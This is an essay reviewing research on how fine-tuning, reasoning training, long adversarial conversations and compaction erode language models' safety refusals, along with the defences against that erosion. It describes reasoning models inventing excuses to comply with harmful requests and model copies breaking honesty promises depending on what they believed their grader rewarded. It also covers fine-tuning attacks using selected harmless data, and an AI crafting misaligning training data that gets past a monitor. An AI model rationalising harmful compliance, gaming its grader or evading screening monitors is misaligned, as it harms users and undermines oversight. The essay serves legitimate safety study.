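Developers also train models to reason through a problem before answering, often using only maths or code. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that this can have a severe effect. The original models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5 per cent of 313 harmful requests, while versions trained for reasoning did so for 60 to 95 per cent. (The bar was low, since the researchers set the threshold at 2 on a harm scale from 1 to 5.)

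The models often justified complying with harmful requests in their own reasoning. When asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although the request had not mentioned this. In more than 85 per cent of such cases, the model's reasoning had identified the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the models also classified 95 to 99 per cent of the requests as unsafe. One model had trained on only 1,000 science and maths problems, and the researchers found none of the common justifications in that data.

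Here the change in the weights also changes the context, because the model's excuse becomes part of its input before it writes the answer. Yong and Bach cite earlier work in which preventing such models from thinking first made them much safer, with no change to their weights. But these excuses accompanied only about 20 to 60 per cent of the unsafe answers, so something else must explain the rest.

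The training method may matter as much as the subject. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared supervised training on worked solutions with reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. Across their comparisons, supervised training raised the rate of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.

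They also give a theoretical reason. Suppose a model can answer a request in several ways. Let s be the chance that a given way is safe, and let w be a weight that grows with its chance of earning a reward. In their theory, reinforcement learning can change the model's safety on that request by at most

|Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

The covariance, Cov(s, w), measures whether safer ways of answering also tend to earn more or less reward, and E[w] is the average weight. A request for help with a crime has no correct numerical answer, so every way of answering it earns the same reward. The covariance is therefore zero, and safety should not change. But the theory derives the ideal response to each request separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all requests, so training on maths can still affect how it answers requests for help with crimes.

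Some models also became less safe, which the average does not show. It includes several base models without safety training, and one of these, a maths model, became much less harmful. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct started out fairly safe, but reinforcement learning on maths raised its rate of harmful answers from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent on the largest test set. That set has 1,000 prompts, so the rise is too big to put down to chance. Two models given supervised training from the same starting point reached 27.5 and 50.3 per cent, so reinforcement learning still did far less damage. However, Yong and Bach found the excuse-making even in models that they list as trained only by reinforcement learning.

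Reinforcement learning may also give a model the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned each copy on invented documents about its grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other set reversed the two.

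They then gave the model a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. An early copy broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a copy from late in training, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. This suggests that training for ability can make good behaviour depend on what the model has learned its grader rewards. Such a model could pass a safety test and behave differently elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show a constraint fading, because this run had no safety training.

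### What protects refusals, and at what cost

Mixing safety examples into the new data can help preserve a model's safety constraints. When Qi and colleagues added 250 of them to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 21.8 per cent instead of 31.8, still well above the original 5.5 per cent. Adding 1,000 did no better. Yong and Bach had more success with reasoning models. Adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to 1,000 science and maths problems raised the refusal rate above 95 per cent, with no measured loss of reasoning ability. In about 37 per cent of its safe replies, the retrained model still produced excuses for complying before it refused.

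A developer can also train the model on safety examples after the harmless data. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples were enough to reduce unsafe answers to zero after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Scores on general tests mostly held up, although one model lost 10.6 points on a reading test. A developer who tries this should check that the model still answers harmless requests.

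Some developers instead add a penalty for unsafe answers to the training objective. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out that this controls only the average. Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests in every category. If training raises that to 99 per cent for nine-tenths of the requests and lowers it to 59 per cent for the rest, the average is unchanged:

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95

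Given how unevenly Qi and colleagues' models lost their refusals, this is a realistic worry.

Another approach is to limit how much the weights can change. LoRA does this by training only a small set of added weights. After training on 100 Alpaca examples with LoRA, Guo and colleagues' Llama model gave unsafe answers to 2.4 per cent of harmful requests, against 75.4 per cent when they trained all the weights. LoRA also preserved nearly all of the model's general knowledge. With 5,000 examples, however, the unsafe rate under LoRA rose to 44.8 per cent.

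More selective methods restrict the direction in which fine-tuning can change the weights. SafeLoRA, described in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), subtracts the weights of an unaligned model from those of its safety-trained version. It treats the difference as the part responsible for safety and adjusts new updates that depart too far from it. This needs no extra data, but the developer must have both sets of weights. *AsFT* (2025) penalises changes that lead away from a similar safety direction, and reports fewer harmful answers at the same task accuracy.

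### Fading or interference

These results give some support to the view that learned behaviour fades. Alpaca contains little or nothing that rewards a model for refusing, and many models refuse less after training on it.

Training on maths problems doesn't reinforce refusals either, yet when Cao and colleagues trained the same models on them for the same number of steps, the refusals held, with one exception. If a lack of reinforcement were enough to remove refusals, both kinds of data should have removed them. Wang and colleagues' results with rewritten instructions are even harder to reconcile with fading, because the answers and the amount of training were identical and the damage still depended on what the model had to unlearn. Both sets of results fit interference much better.

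Interference can still be destructive, and it is less certain how much of the original safety training survives it. The probes are weaker evidence of survival than they seem because, as Cao and colleagues note, even base models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A model could lose everything that safety training had added and still pass that test. The quick recovery after ten safety examples suggests more strongly that some of the training survives, and it resembles the fast relearning in older experiments on forgetting. To confirm this, researchers would need to give the same ten examples to a model that had never learned to refuse. If that model learned just as quickly, the recovery would show only that refusing is easy to teach.

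## How deliberate fine-tuning attacks differ

In a deliberate fine-tuning attack, someone fine-tunes a model to remove its trained constraints. The training process is the same one a company uses to build a customer chatbot, but the attacker chooses data to weaken those constraints and can keep trying until the model stops refusing.

Long conversations and compaction change only what the model reads, which affects how long the loss lasts, how many people it reaches and what repairs it:

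| | Deliberate attack | Harmless fine-tuning | Long conversation | Compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts, and why | Someone who wants the model to stop refusing | A developer adapting the model to a job | A user talking or working as usual | Software making room in the context |
| What changes | The weights | The weights | The context, which grows | The context, which may lose an instruction |
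| Does a fresh conversation restore the behaviour? | No | No | Usually, unless saved memory carries the effect over | Yes, if the user gives the instruction again |
| Reach | Everyone who uses a copy of the altered model | Everyone who uses the adapted model | One user, in one conversation | One job, though an agent's mistake can harm other people |
| Size and predictability of the loss | Often large, and the attacker can test for it | Anything from none to severe, and hard to predict | Varies by model and subject, and some models become safer | The agent loses the whole instruction but may never break it |
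| How to detect it | Test the altered model, since screening the data can miss an attack | Test the model before and after training | Compare early and late replies with those in a new conversation | Check whether the summary contains the instruction |
| What repairs it | The original weights, or new safety training | The same | A new conversation, or sometimes a reminder | Restating the instruction |

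### A loss in every copy

An attack needs very little openly harmful data. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that as Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, harmful requests produced less and less of the internal activity that normally goes with a refusal, and attacks succeeded more often. This happened even with LoRA, which had largely protected the same model from 100 ordinary examples in Guo and colleagues' tests. Limiting how much the weights can change therefore seems to help more against accidents than against attacks.

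General damage to the model does not explain why fine-tuning on harmful data removes its refusals. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, trained Llama 2 7B on openly harmful data and, separately, on 100 random examples from Alpaca. Its score on a ten-point test of general ability fell from 5.40 to about 3.6 in both cases. Its harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.18 to 3.55 after training on the harmful data, but was 1.13 after training on the random examples.

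The attacker alters a copy, so the developer's own model keeps its refusals and the attack reaches only the people who use the altered version. An attacker may keep that version on a private computer or publish its weights for anyone to download. The developer can't recall published weights. Someone who fine-tunes a model through a company's online service usually gets a version that stays on the company's servers, where the company can test or withdraw it.

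Accidental losses are much harder to predict than deliberate ones. Harmless training clearly weakened refusals in only some of the versions that Cao and colleagues made. Training on 100 random Alpaca examples left Guan and colleagues' Llama 2 unharmed, but similar examples badly weakened Guo and colleagues' Llama 3.1. The models and training settings were different, and a developer could easily expect the first result and get the second. An attacker who gets a disappointing result can change the data and train again.

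### A hostile user who keeps asking

An attacker who can't change the weights can still pressure a model through conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested this on three open-weight models. Each conversation began with a request for specialised medical advice or dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing that goal, and a classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

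| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. On the medical request, GPT-OSS-20B lost 44 points between the first reply and the sixth, or about 9 points per reply. It lost another 18 over the next 45 replies, or 0.4 points per reply. Testing only the first reply would have missed nearly all of the problem, but six replies would have been enough to catch most of it.

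These losses are as large as those from some fine-tuning attacks, but they did not last beyond the conversation. The researchers ran 2,500 long conversations for each model and request, each with no earlier conversation in its context. Every conversation began with the same 85 to 100 per cent chance of a safe reply, however badly the previous one had ended. After a successful fine-tuning attack, even the first reply would be unsafe.

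The experiment can't separate the effects of the number of messages, the user's text and the model's own replies, because all three grew together. Salmani and Lewis do not claim that accumulated context is the only cause of the decline. Their best evidence that the history mattered is that the classifier generally rated the simulated user's messages as safer over time, while the model's replies kept getting worse. If the model had reacted only to the latest message, its replies should have improved too. But a message can look harmless on its own and still refer back to a dangerous request ("and the next step?").

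The study also has no comparison with a friendly user. To measure the effect of the hostility, I would want equally long conversations about something else that end with the same harmful request. The results also depend on a single classifier, which may judge a reply more harshly because of the hostile messages before it. The study shows that persistence can weaken refusals, but it tested only two requests, which is too few to estimate how often this happens.

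A user may persist out of desperation rather than hostility. Our hypothetical user with an eating disorder might ask for the crash diet ten times in one evening. The context would then contain repeated requests, much as it would with an attacker, along with each partial concession the model had made.

### Harmless data chosen to do damage

Fine-tuning attacks do not always need harmful data. Guan and colleagues also selected 100 harmless examples for their likely effect on safety. After training on these, Llama 2 7B scored 3.47 for harmfulness with examples from Alpaca and 3.71 with examples from Dolly, about the same as after training on openly harmful data. Training on the full datasets gave scores of only 1.38 and 1.61. An ordinary developer who used a full dataset would have trained on the same examples without much harm, because the damage came from concentrating them.

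Examples chosen using one model also weakened the safety constraints of models from other companies and of a version of Llama 2 ten times larger. Much of the damage remained after further training on 2,000 ordinary examples. At high learning rates, it fell more sharply when those examples were clinical questions, which were unlike the data used in the first stage. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, which can evidently remove harmful behaviour as well as safe behaviour.

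Moderation tools flagged far fewer of the selected examples than of those in a standard harmful dataset, because the selected examples contained nothing harmful. Adding as few as five safety examples to the training data reduced the harm, but an attacker who controls the training would leave them out.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on ordinary harmless data, data with rewritten instructions and openly harmful data. Harmfulness scores on one test were 1.00 to 1.13 after the harmless data, 2.08 to 2.82 after the rewritten data and 4.59 to 4.74 after the harmful data. The rewritten data therefore raised harmfulness roughly 30 to 50 per cent as much as the harmful data did. A content classifier flagged all of the harmful data and none of the rewritten data.

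Everyday use might not reveal the damage either. One of the models trained on rewritten data refused 3.5 per cent of ordinary instructions, compared with 3.0 per cent before training, so a company that checked only whether its chatbot still answered customers normally would not notice the damage.

AI can also do the attacker's work. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, set Claude the task of misaligning a small research model with training data that could get past a monitor like those Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against that monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts. Practice makes a large difference. If only 2 per cent of attempts worked and each was independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be

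1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

An outsider would probably find it harder to make hundreds of attempts unnoticed. Anthropic never deployed the resulting models, and data screening is only one of its defences. The experiment still shows that passing a screen is weak evidence that training data is safe, especially if whoever wrote the data could test it against the same screen.

### Whether intent matters

A training step depends on the model's current weights, the data and the training settings, not on the trainer's purpose. An attacker and a careless developer who train the same model on the same data with the same settings get the same result.

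Wang and colleagues argue that harmful data and the damaging kind of harmless data have much the same effect, because both train a model to answer instructions it used to refuse. One model initially refused 98 per cent of the instructions in the harmful dataset and 34 per cent of those in the rewritten harmless one. After training, it refused 1 per cent and 2 per cent respectively. The researchers also compared how training changed the weights, using a similarity score on which 1 means the changes had the same direction. Across all the weights compared, the changes from the harmful data scored 0.14 with those from the rewritten data and 0.11 with those from the original harmless data, which is hardly a difference. The gap widened to 0.13 against 0.04 in the 5 per cent of weights where the two harmless runs differed most. With a second harmful dataset it was only 0.23 against 0.20. I find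 the behavioural evidence for a shared mechanism much more convincing than the evidence from the weights.

Intent can still affect the result if it appears in the training data. Researchers have found this in emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that became misaligned after training on insecure code. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, almost no misalignment appeared. The model apparently learned something different from the bad code because the text included that reason, whatever the researchers themselves intended.

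Emergent misalignment can occur without a hostile trainer. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) notes that training on wrong answers in one narrow area can cause it inadvertently, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists studies that produced it with harmless or unrelated data. Its measured rate depends on the data, the model and the training setup, so a developer can't infer much from someone else's result.

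A test of refusals can also miss the effects of fine-tuning. The model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, although it misbehaved in other ways. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a direction in Qwen2.5-32B's activations that causes broad misalignment. In the settings they tested, developers could screen for this direction and reduce its effect. But only some training methods relied on it, so a check that works for one method may miss the problem in another.

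Intent affects which defences work. A company that weakens its chatbot by accident will usually cooperate with a fix, such as mixing safety examples into its fine-tuning data. An attacker will remove the fix or look for data that gets around it. Testing the finished model for both refusals and wider misbehaviour is more dependable, because it doesn't require guessing why someone chose the data. A company that hosts fine-tuned models can require this test before anyone uses them, but it can't require it for models that people download and alter themselves.

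For conversations, Salmani and Lewis suggest safeguards that look for repeated pursuit of the same harmful goal instead of judging each message separately. This could detect both the attacker and the desperate user, but they need different responses. A company might reasonably suspend the attacker's account, but suspending the account of someone in crisis could cut them off when they most need a careful reply.
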